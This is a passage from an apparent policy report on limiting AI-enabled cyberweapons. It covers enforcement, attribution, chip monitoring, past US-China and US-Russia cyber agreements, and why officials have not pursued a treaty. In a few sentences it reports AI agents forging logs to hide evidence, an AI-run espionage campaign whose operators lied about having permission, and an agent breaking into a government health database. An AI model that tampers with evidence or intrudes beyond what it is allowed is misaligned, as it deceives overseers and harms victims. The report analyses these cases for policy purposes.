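A ban on possessing AI-enabled cyberweapons probably belongs in the first row. With a 2 percent chance of detection, a cheater would go undetected for about fifty years on average. If d is 0.9, the ban holds only if secretly keeping the weapons is worth less than 18 percent of the value of the whole agreement. It seems very unlikely to be worth so little, because governments also value the same agents for espionage.

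A ban on destructive use is easier to enforce than a ban on possession because the victim nearly always notices an attack, though it must still identify the attacker and be willing to act. If the victim notices every attack, identifies the attacker half the time and acts on 40 percent of those findings, the effective chance of detection is 20 percent. The agreement can then withstand a temptation to cheat ten times as large as the ban on possession can.

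Enforcement also depends on willingness to act on violations, which is easy to overlook. NIPP (2026), the think tank where Michaela Dodge works, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting other countries over violations, because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better detection alone would achieve little. If the victim in the example acted on 4 percent of its findings instead of 40, a ban on use would be as weak as a ban on possession.

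False accusations also weaken an agreement. If a state that complies still has a 5 percent chance each year of being wrongly blamed for an attack and losing the agreement, complying is worth less, and the limit falls from 1.8 to about 0.9. Accidents with AI agents would have the same effect if the other side treated them as deliberate, so an agreement should have a separate procedure for them.

The model assumes that the future matters a good deal to both sides. A government that expects a war next month may care very little about next year, and the last column shows how quickly the limit falls. A ban on attacking power grids is therefore likely to be weakest just before a war, when an attack would be most useful. But the only penalty in the model is the end of the agreement, so sanctions or retaliation would make cheating less attractive than the table suggests.

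### Working out who did it

The main difficulty in checking compliance with a ban on use is establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators begin with what the attacker left behind, such as code, altered files, log entries and the addresses of servers that received stolen data. They compare these with evidence from earlier attacks. Military hacking units tend to develop and reuse their own tools, as Reinhold and Reuter explain, so a familiar piece of code or a recurring phrase can point to a particular group. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or information from spies, which they rarely want to publish.

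Attackers can fake much of this evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Attribution also takes time. The US government took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, and the US and British governments took nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. Officials probably had a good idea who was responsible sooner, since these delays include the time governments took to decide to speak. A delay of several months would be acceptable under a treaty enforced through sanctions, but not in a crisis a hotline is meant to defuse.

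AI agents can make attacks harder to investigate. If many groups use the same few models, their code may reflect the model's style more than their own. Agents can also tamper with evidence as they work, as OpenAI's models did when they forged logs at Hugging Face. And one group can use agents to run many operations at once, which leaves investigators less time for each.

However, an AI company may have better evidence than investigators have had before. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign step by step because the attackers used its service. A treaty could require companies to preserve records of such attacks and pass them to a joint investigation. But American and Chinese companies would be reluctant to give their customers' data to a foreign government, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no records with any company.

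Defenders can use AI for attribution as well. A model may detect similarities in style that attackers did not know they had and so did not disguise. But Reinhold and Reuter warn that an attacker who learned how such a model had been trained could copy it and design an attack that the original would attribute to the wrong country. A government might also struggle to persuade its allies of a conclusion drawn by a system whose reasoning cannot be explained.

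Tracing an attack to a computer, or even to the agency behind it, does not show what the government intended. Rogers made this point about human hackers, and the problem is more serious with AI agents because they can stray from their orders. An agent's instructions would often show what the government intended, but the attacker will usually keep them on its own servers.

Proxies add another step to checking compliance. Rogers described "cyber mercenaries", groups outside the government that follow its strategic direction, and warned that nobody could judge compliance without separating their attacks from the state's own. As skilled attacks become cheaper, more groups will be able to carry them out, and a government will have more plausible suspects to blame.

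A treaty can be written so that violations are easier to prove. The second version of the illustrative hospital clause obliges each government to take reasonable measures against attacks from its territory. Under that version, a victim that had traced an attack to servers in Russia would not have to prove that the Russian government had ordered it. The victim could ask that government to shut down the servers and hand over the records, and a refusal would be much easier to prove than a secret order.

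### Monitoring chips and training runs

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the strongest AI models, and inspectors can count chips. Several proposals would therefore monitor computing power instead of software.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one of the most detailed proposals for checking compliance. Each AI chip would come with a small security processor in a tamper-resistant case, which could reliably report what the chip had done or block uses that broke agreed rules. An international body would approve the design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. If the United States and China did not trust each other's security processors, a device could contain one from each side and lock itself whenever their results differed.

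Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. Large-scale cheating would be risky even if they tested only one device in a thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. (The chance of missing them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.)

A system like this could show that a data centre had done a training run above an agreed size, or that a developer had tested a model before releasing it. That would help with an agreement on who may build the strongest models, and could support a rule that developers must measure a model's hacking ability before releasing the model.

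It would do much less to control attacks, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on using or adapting a model, and that one might be enough to steal it. They accept these gaps because they are mainly concerned with the most powerful models. The gaps are more serious for cyberweapons, because an attacker needs few chips to run even a very large open-weight model.

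Inspectors also cannot tell from the chips why somebody is using a model. When a bank asks an AI agent to break into its own network, the chips do the same kind of calculations as when a spy asks the agent to break into the bank. A security processor might confirm that an approved model was running, or that a filter had checked each request. But the filter would need information about whether the bank had given permission, which is not on the chip. Attackers can also lie about having permission, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did. Inspectors could learn more by reading the requests, but no intelligence service would let a rival do that.

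Training is ambiguous in the same way, because hacking ability comes largely with general programming skill. An inspector who knew the exact size of a training run would still not know whether the developer wanted a model that could hack or one that could program.

A limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities where they were. Finke also argues that if governments had no technical means of stopping one another's AI development, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even good monitoring would then leave the problem of enforcement unsolved.

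### Agreements that nobody checks

States have often signed arms control agreements without any system for checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University in Sweden and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can verify what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, was at the lowest level, with no oversight at all.

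The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so more careful work may change the exact figure. But if it is even roughly right, a lack of verification does not by itself prevent governments from reaching an agreement. Opponents of a cyber treaty must therefore also argue that an unverified agreement would be useless or harmful.

The figure does not show that unverified agreements work. It counts agreements that states signed, whether or not they kept them, and leaves out negotiations that failed because nobody could find a way to verify compliance. It also gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as a major nuclear treaty.

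States could still see what others were doing under some agreements with "no oversight". The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, but spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Coe and Vaynman would expect states to leave out inspections in such cases because they did not need them. A ban on attacking hospitals has only part of this advantage. Everyone can see that a hospital has closed, but they may not know who attacked it, whereas an observer who saw a battleship in a Japanese shipyard knew whose it was.

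Tefera and colleagues found that governments had largely stopped making verified agreements, with 17 new ones in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification depends on mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman's theory is more hopeful because it holds that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Vaynman now argues that political uncertainty inside rival states, after a change of leader or during social unrest, can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). A new government in Washington, Moscow or Beijing might therefore make a rival more interested in limiting cyberweapons, but it would not make the software easier to inspect.

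## Whether past cyber agreements restrained anyone

Governments sometimes keep promises that nobody can properly check, so the record of earlier cyber agreements matters as much as the theory of verification. In the best-documented case, the United States and China promised in 2015 not to steal each other's trade secrets. Chinese hacking of Western companies fell sharply, but the decline began more than a year before the promise, and American officials were reporting renewed theft by 2018. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure has been less effective, and an American attempt in 2021 to put 16 sectors off limits to Russian hackers had little lasting effect.

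### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, the first time it had charged foreign officials with this kind of theft. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on anyone who profited from such theft. That August, weeks before Xi Jinping's first state visit to the United States, officials told the Washington Post that they were drafting sanctions against Chinese companies. One official described the message to China as "enough is enough", according to The Hill's *WH drafting possible sanctions against China for hacks*.

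Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit. The two sides made progress in an all-night meeting, and the Obama administration reportedly put the sanctions on hold (Fortune, 2015). On September 25, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property to give companies a competitive advantage.

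The promise did not cover spying for national security. American officials blamed China for stealing records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, a theft discovered that year, but the promise would not have covered it. Xi also admitted no wrongdoing, and Brookings notes that he had just told the Wall Street Journal that China's government did not steal commercial secrets in any form. But according to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021), no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between commercial and security spying. Two months after the promise, the G20 governments adopted almost the same wording.

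The main evidence of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, searched its records from early 2013 to mid-2016, which came from client investigations, a monitoring service and its detection products. It found that 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests had broken into victims' networks 262 times, including 182 times in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

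Because the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement, FireEye did not regard the agreement as a turning point. It credited the decline to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the summit. In the cases FireEye described, they mostly collected passwords, installed backdoors or prepared files for removal. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave a network. This matters because the two governments had promised only to refrain from stealing such secrets, so the break-ins alone did not violate the agreement.

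FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. Later that summer it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast, partly because its investigations had become smaller and shorter, according to International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

Its count is incomplete because FireEye could see only part of the world's networks. The monthly figures also seem to include every intrusion still under way, not just new ones, since 262 intrusions over forty months averages fewer than seven a month. Some of the decline may therefore reflect companies removing hackers sooner. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the most recent figures might rise as more victims discovered old break-ins. The FBI reported a 53 percent increase in economic espionage from 2014 to 2015, according to The Cipher Brief, but most of 2015 had passed before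 the promise.

### Reorganisation, stealth or restraint

China was also reorganising its armed forces during this period, but the Strategic Support Force, which took over the army's cyber units, was created on December 31, 2015, too late to have started a decline that began in mid-2014. Xi's anti-corruption campaign could have contributed, because it had been under way since early 2013 and targeted officers who used state resources for their own purposes. The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing best because they came just before the decline, but this is only suggestive, since several other things changed in the same two years.

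Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. Segal and Laskai describe espionage shifting from the army's hackers, who were relatively easy to detect, to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. By 2022 the ministry was conducting most of China's cyber espionage abroad, often by exploiting software flaws or entering through a victim's suppliers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022).

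Segal and Laskai report that FireEye counted sixty intrusions in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016, a fall to about one sixth. Better stealth could explain some of this fall, because the count includes only intrusions that investigators detected. If stealth halved the share they detected, the true number still fell to about a third. For the true number to have stayed the same, that share would have had to fall from, say, 60 percent to 10 percent.

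Some details suggest that the decline was at least partly real. One group that had attacked several American organisations through 2014 seems to have stopped attacking them, but it kept breaking into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Hackers who had only learned to hide better would have had no reason to leave American victims alone. But this group appears to have changed course before the summit, so its shift is better evidence for the effect of American pressure than of the promise.

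### Whether China broke the promise

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). That month the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) collected evidence of renewed theft. The security company CrowdStrike had seen Chinese hacking increase, and FireEye had seen inactive groups start hacking again. But the trade office was defending tariffs on China, so it had a reason to emphasise violations. Its earlier report on the subject had given no specifics about thefts after 2015, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*.

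Some of the strongest evidence of Chinese theft concerns hacking before the summit, so it doesn't show that China broke its promise. The trade office relied on an October 2018 indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers accused of targeting 13 companies, partly for the design of an airliner engine. Prosecutors dated that conspiracy from January 2010 to May 2015. A 2017 indictment of three people from the Chinese security company Boyusec is more relevant because it covers theft after the summit. Prosecutors said hackers had taken data from Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment, between December 2015 and March 2016, but they did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft.

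Researchers outside the US government also concluded that China was not keeping its word. *Hacking for ca$h* (The Strategist, 2018) reports this finding from a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with American and German partners. *Careful what you wish for*, another analysis for the institute in The Strategist, accepted that there were fewer intrusions than before but called China's adherence "incomplete and imperfect at best".

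There are several possible reasons why the theft resumed. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may never have intended to stop, only to avoid being caught. Or it may have seen little point in keeping its promise once the Trump administration had imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investments. Burke adds that Xi may have regarded the promise as a personal commitment to Obama.

Burke also blames the wording, because much technology has both civilian and military uses. FireEye found hackers collecting data on navigation technology, which could help a company or an army, and it could not classify such thefts without knowing who used the data. The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 is similarly hard to classify, since outsiders do not know whether the attackers wanted commercial or military secrets.

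The most plausible explanation is that American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the hacking, and that the promise helped keep it low for a year or two. Even that would be an achievement for an agreement without inspectors, but it falls well short of ending the theft.

### The norm against damaging infrastructure

The infrastructure norm is broader than the 2015 promise, and no state threatened a specific penalty for breaking it. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the experts who agreed on the norm in 2015 came from 20 countries, including Russia, China, Israel and the United States. Other governments or the press have since blamed all four of these countries for operations against infrastructure.

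| Operation | What happened | Who is blamed | How the norm applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours | Russian military intelligence | A clear breach if the attribution is right |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destroyed data at Ukrainian banks, power companies and other firms, then spread worldwide | Russian military intelligence | The damage in Ukraine looks intentional, but the damage elsewhere may not have been |
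| Iran's port at Bandar Abbas, May 2020 | Ships and lorries were held up for days | Israel, according to American press reports | Israel could call it a response to an attempted attack on its water systems |
| Iranian petrol stations, October 2021 | Payment systems failed across the country | Israel, according to American press reports | Hard to reconcile with the norm |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | Hidden access to American water, energy and transport systems | China, which denies it | Unclear, because nothing has been damaged |
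| Caracas, January 2026 | Much of the city lost power as American forces seized Venezuela's president | The United States, whose president credited "a certain expertise" | Depends on whether the military operation was lawful |

Russia is blamed for the worst of these. The attack on Ukraine's grid came less than six months after Russia's expert had agreed to the norm. Hackers cut power to part of Kyiv a year later. In 2022, Ukraine stopped malware designed to black out its eastern regions, and Wydra (2025) attributes that malware to Russian state-sponsored groups. In February 2018, seven governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, which the White House estimated had caused about $10 billion in damage. Moscow denied responsibility.

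The United States and its allies have also carried out operations that they would condemn from a rival. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges usually attributed to the United States and Israel, came before the norm. So did the hacking of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, which was linked to British intelligence by leaked documents. *Revisiting past cyber operations in light of new cyber norms* (Broeders, de Busser and colleagues, 2022) reassesses five operations, including these two, the 2015 grid attack and NotPetya. American operators have also reportedly placed code in Russia's power grid, which is similar to what Washington accuses Volt Typhoon of doing.

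The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that such access seemed to be a worse problem than in 2015, when governments agreed on the norm. It also judged that states ignored the norms against malicious activity so routinely that they could undermine confidence in the whole process. In the American case, the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* reports little sign of ordinary spying and concludes that the intruders were preparing for sabotage.

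No publicly known cyberattack has kept a foreign city without power for days in peacetime. Supporters of the norm can cite this as evidence that it works, but governments may hold back for other reasons. Long blackouts are hard to cause by hacking, the victim might retaliate, and using hidden access usually reveals it. The Economic and Security Review Commission says China's armed forces plan to attack American infrastructure in a crisis or war, so Volt Typhoon may be waiting for one.

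### Biden's list of 16 sectors

In May 2021 a ransomware gang based in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline and stopped much of the fuel supply to the US East Coast for about a week. When President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on June 16, he gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits to attack. These were the sectors the US government classifies as critical infrastructure, which include energy, water and hospitals, but also hotels and shopping centres. Biden said the United States would respond if Russia broke these norms, but did not say how. Putin did not publicly accept the list, though the two presidents agreed that their experts would discuss cybersecurity.

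Hackers soon tested the arrangement. In early July REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by the American company Kaseya. Biden phoned Putin and demanded action. Days later the gang's websites went offline, for reasons that remain unclear, but they were back in September. That month another gang, BlackMatter, attacked an Iowa grain cooperative, although food and agriculture were on Biden's list. BlackMatter had advertised that it would spare some critical infrastructure, but when the cooperative objected, the gang replied that the cooperative did not qualify. Around the same time, an FBI deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown.

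In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil at Washington's request. The arrests are the best evidence that the exchange had some effect, since they left a record and presumably required some sacrifice from the Russian authorities. But Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, and Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it could lose by opposing an invasion. After Russia invaded in February, the cyber talks ended.

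The FBI's figures do not show a lasting improvement. The bureau began tracking ransomware complaints from critical infrastructure in June 2021 and received 649 by the end of that year, or about 93 a month. It received 870 in 2022 (about 73 a month) and 1,193 in 2023 (about 99 a month). The dip in 2022 came mostly after the talks had ended, so the war is a likelier explanation. The war divided gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members, and new sanctions made victims more reluctant to pay. The figures also include complaints about gangs from other countries, and many victims never report an attack.

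Later attacks hit healthcare and water, which were both on the list, and in some ways were worse than Colonial Pipeline. Iyengar reports in *The Cyber Conundrum* that in 2024 Russian hackers attacked Change Healthcare, an American payments company, affecting nearly 200 million people. In January of that year, hackers made a water tank in a small Texas town overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. The security company Mandiant linked them to a group in Russia.

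Biden was asking Putin to control criminals who brought money into Russia and embarrassed the United States. Obama had asked Xi to restrain hackers who mostly worked for the Chinese government, and Xi wanted a successful state visit.

### Measuring attacks that did not happen

Counting violations can show that a promise was broken, but not that it had no effect. A state that attacked five power companies after promising to attack none might have attacked fifty without the promise. Governments also conceal their operations, so outsiders cannot tell which norms states follow and which they only hope others will follow. Participants raised this problem at a workshop described by Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020).

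A better test is to compare targets that a promise covers with similar ones that it does not. In a hypothetical example, a country's hackers attack 100 commercial firms and 100 government offices a year. Their government then promises to leave the firms alone, and the numbers fall to 40 and 70. Attacks on firms would probably have fallen by a similar share without the promise, to about 70, so the promise might account for about 30 of the drop of 60. That estimate would be too high if the hackers had switched from firms to offices. Even this rough calculation is impossible with FireEye's figures, because they do not separate commercial theft from other espionage.

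The financial damage is even harder to use as evidence. One commission estimated that the United States lost more than $300 billion a year to intellectual property theft, but that figure includes theft that didn't involve hacking. Stolen plans are also not always useful. Austin (2026) quotes two European researchers who argue that a country with all the blueprints for a weapon would still lack much of what it needed to build it.

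Recent research has not solved these problems. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, studied how the EU puts the UN norms into practice and found the strongest results where laws set out duties and gave somebody the power to enforce them. The study measures how well European governments protect their own systems and cooperate, not whether they or anyone else attack less. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) found that existing frameworks, including the UN norms, often fail to make clear what responsible conduct requires. Unless researchers agree on what it requires, they cannot count violations consistently.

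The data on attacks are also poor. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study funded by Britain's NCSC, warns that large datasets of attacks on infrastructure rely heavily on media reports and may not be representative. Its researchers instead used freedom of information requests to obtain incident reports that British operators must file with regulators. But operators are only required to report incidents that significantly affect a service's continuity, so an intruder who stayed hidden and disrupted nothing, as Volt Typhoon did, could be missing from these records too.

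AI agents let a government run many more operations, so researchers will need to look at both the number and the share of attacks that hit protected targets.

### Promises with and without threats

The 2015 promise was narrow, and the United States had sanctions ready as a penalty. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, listed the threat of sanctions among the causes of the decline, according to NDTV. The infrastructure norm is broad and came with no such threat, and states have repeatedly broken it. The contrast suggests but does not prove that narrow promises work if a threat backs them.

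Three cases that differ in so many ways are too few to establish this. China's government also controlled most of the hackers, was already reorganising them, and wanted a good relationship with Washington. Any of these might have mattered more than the wording. Governments also tend to make threats where they expect them to work, which makes threats look more effective than they are. The 2021 exchange does not help decide between the explanations either, because Biden's threat was vague, his list was long and Putin had promised nothing.

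The cases do support the more modest conclusions that a government can reduce its hacking of a particular country when it has something to lose, and that agreeing to a norm does not stop a government that sees a large advantage in breaking it.

Threats also seem to work only while the target can still avoid the penalty by complying. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by changing its behaviour. By late 2018 its exports already faced American tariffs, imposed over a much longer list of complaints, so returning to its 2015 promise would not have removed them. Washington has also weakened its threats by not carrying them out. According to Iyengar, in 2025 it dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone networks, weeks after agreeing a trade truce.

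A future agreement could at least produce better evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses noted that the 2015 promise lacked clear measures of compliance. Before signing, governments could decide which incidents to count and who would count them, and collect a year or two of figures for comparison. They would still miss hidden intrusions, but they could avoid arguing later about what the promise meant.

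## Why officials have not pursued a treaty

The mixed record of past cyber agreements only partly explains why officials have shown so little interest in a treaty on AI-enabled cyberweapons. The 2015 promise on trade secrets had some effect, and governments could have tried to improve on it. Instead, officials under three American presidents have turned away from arms control for cyber operations or AI. Earlier officials mostly doubted that it could work, while the Trump administration objects to international limits on AI in general. Officials may also have unstated reasons, such as the value of hacking to intelligence agencies.

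### Whether officials ignored the problem

Officials have paid a lot of attention to the risk. In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were only months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). On November 12 President Trump's AI task force met to discuss AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Reuters. Its members considered how operators of critical infrastructure could report such attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described planned national standards that would require AI developers to report incidents.

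Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI was a matter for the Council partly because it makes expertise in cyberattacks easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

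A treaty is a different matter. No government seems to have publicly proposed an agreement specifically to limit states' own use of AI-enabled cyberweapons, though one may have done so in private. Several proposals come close:

- Türkiye suggested voluntary norms for the most capable models and limits on access to them, which would mainly affect developers and buyers.
- Russia's outline for a convention covers information technology in general, and its November proposal on AI concerns criminals.
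- By US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions, which would leave out most cyber operations.

AI companies have asked for international rules, but they have not concentrated on cyberweapons either. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Security Council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. He asked for common standards on misuse more broadly.

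### What officials have said

In October 2015, Chris Painter, then the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, said, "I don't think it makes sense to have a cyberarms treaty," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department Cyber Coordinator*. He said he did not know what a "cyberarm" was, because people use the same piece of code for attack, defence and research, and asked, "How do you actually control that piece of code?"

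The New York Times and the Wilson Center's *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* both described the United States and China as negotiating a pledge to spare each other's infrastructure. Painter also said such reports were "never true". The accounts may differ partly because diplomats can discuss a political pledge without regarding it as arms control.

Painter's argument works well against a ban on possessing cyberweapons, but not against the reported pledge, which would have limited only conduct. In the same talk, he called China's new promise on trade secrets, which also limited conduct, "very significant". He was open to agreements on conduct, at least when they were not treaties.

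James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, also criticised the idea of cyber arms control around this time. He told a Senate committee that he would rather concentrate on better defences, according to Communications of the ACM.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained his doubts about arms control at greater length after leaving office. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that AI required "more innovative approaches than arms control" and gave five reasons. The first two were the problems of verification and dual use, and the others were these:

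- Arms control has dealt mainly with threats between states. AI also creates threats from terrorists and from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.
- In the United States, competing private companies develop AI, so more people would have to take part in the talks.
- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, whereas negotiators knew roughly what a nuclear warhead could do.

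The arguments about terrorists and private companies are weaker than the other arguments against a treaty. Two governments that fear the same terrorists have something to agree on. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and the industry helped work out the inspection procedures. Sullivan was also writing about AI in general, and he still wanted talks to begin immediately because the nuclear agreements had taken years to design.

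Trump administration officials object to restriction itself. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he told the Council that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a new global structure. In June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Better verification would not answer these objections, because the officials are not objecting to the risk of cheating.

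Opinions in Washington differ. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements with China that would put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return for constraints on Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, quote him and disagree. They want technical experts to exchange safety methods, and they think the talks should not aim for a treaty or even norms.

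Distrust of agreements with China extends beyond the president's party. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had doubts even about an emergency channel, telling Semafor in May 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner".

### The race with China

Washington's belief that it is in a race best explains its present position. Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). His adviser David Sacks likewise said that "we have to win this AI race". Aalok Mehta of the Washington think tank CSIS said in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all contest (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*).

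The administration opposes strong rules at home for the same reason, which suggests that its talk of a race is sincere. An official who worried only about Chinese cheating could still favour rules for American companies, since Washington could enforce those itself. But Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said direct government control would slow the "innovation cycle that is to our benefit" (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). He preferred to work with industry, and his office was running pilot projects on defence infrastructure and rural hospitals.

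Painter and Clapper had rejected cyber arms control by 2015, long before the present competition over AI models, so that competition is not the only reason officials have not pursued a treaty. It is also a weak argument against a narrow ban on attacks, because such a ban would not slow American companies down.

China might well have refused an American proposal. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American attempt to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the choice of delegates, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

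Sullivan believes Chinese leaders now see the matter as more urgent than they did then. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, says Anthropic's Mythos model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". China might therefore be more willing to accept limits now, but Americans who expect to stay ahead have less reason to offer them. Some also fear that China would use its weaker position to win concessions, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

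### Russia's part

Western governments distrusted the idea of a cyber treaty long before AI agents existed, because Russia was its main sponsor. But they seem to have cared at least as much about what a treaty contained as about who proposed it. They did not take up similar ideas from other people, such as Clarke and Knake's treaty or Microsoft's convention. And many EU members signed the UN cybercrime convention, which Russia had campaigned for, after negotiators removed most of the speech offences from it.

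Suspicion of Russia has sometimes gone further than the content of the proposed rules justifies. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief argued that even cyber norms serve Russian interests, and that the State Department is naive to think it can change other countries' behaviour by signing them up to norms. Yet the United States had promoted voluntary norms partly as an alternative to Russia's treaty.

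Russia's record on other weapons is a better reason for suspicion. Kitson (2026) reported in October, in *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*, that Russia had refused to back an immediate ban. In 2023 a Russian diplomat acknowledged at the UN that many delegations gave priority to human control, but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Hiebert quotes the remark in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* and describes Ukraine as a laboratory for robot combat. Russia evidently has no general preference for binding rules. It asks for them on information, where it fears foreign influence, but resists them on weapons it is developing for the battlefield.

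### What intelligence agencies would lose

A treaty banning hidden access to foreign networks would take away something intelligence agencies rely on. If the agencies' interests shaped policy, governments would accept limits that still allow spying and avoid limits on access, which is largely what they have done. The UN norms do not forbid espionage, the 2015 promise covered only commercial theft, and the American doctrine of persistent engagement requires continuous work inside rivals' networks.

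This evidence is indirect, because no official seems to have said publicly that the United States should refuse a treaty to keep its access, and an official who thought so would have little reason to say it. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, came closest to describing diplomacy in these terms. She supported the new AI talks in July 2026 partly because they would help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). But she was arguing for talks and did not mention a treaty.

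The interests of intelligence agencies also do not explain why governments have not proposed a narrower ban. An agency could promise never to shut down a hospital and still copy files from ministries. It might oppose making that promise if it expected demands for inspections to follow, but this is a guess about private discussions.

Secrecy may have limited public pressure more than it influenced officials. Before 2025, people outside government had few detailed accounts of what an AI model could do during a real intrusion. The politics changed quickly when a company published evidence of a model's abilities. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China but found little interest. In May 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". But knowing more does not necessarily make people favour a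 treaty, since Clapper and Sullivan had access to secret information and still did not recommend one.

A successful cyber operation leaves the public nothing as visible as a nuclear test. Nuclear weapons were secret too, but their tests were hard to hide. In 1954, fallout from an American test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which helped start an international campaign against testing.

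### Forums, staff and attention

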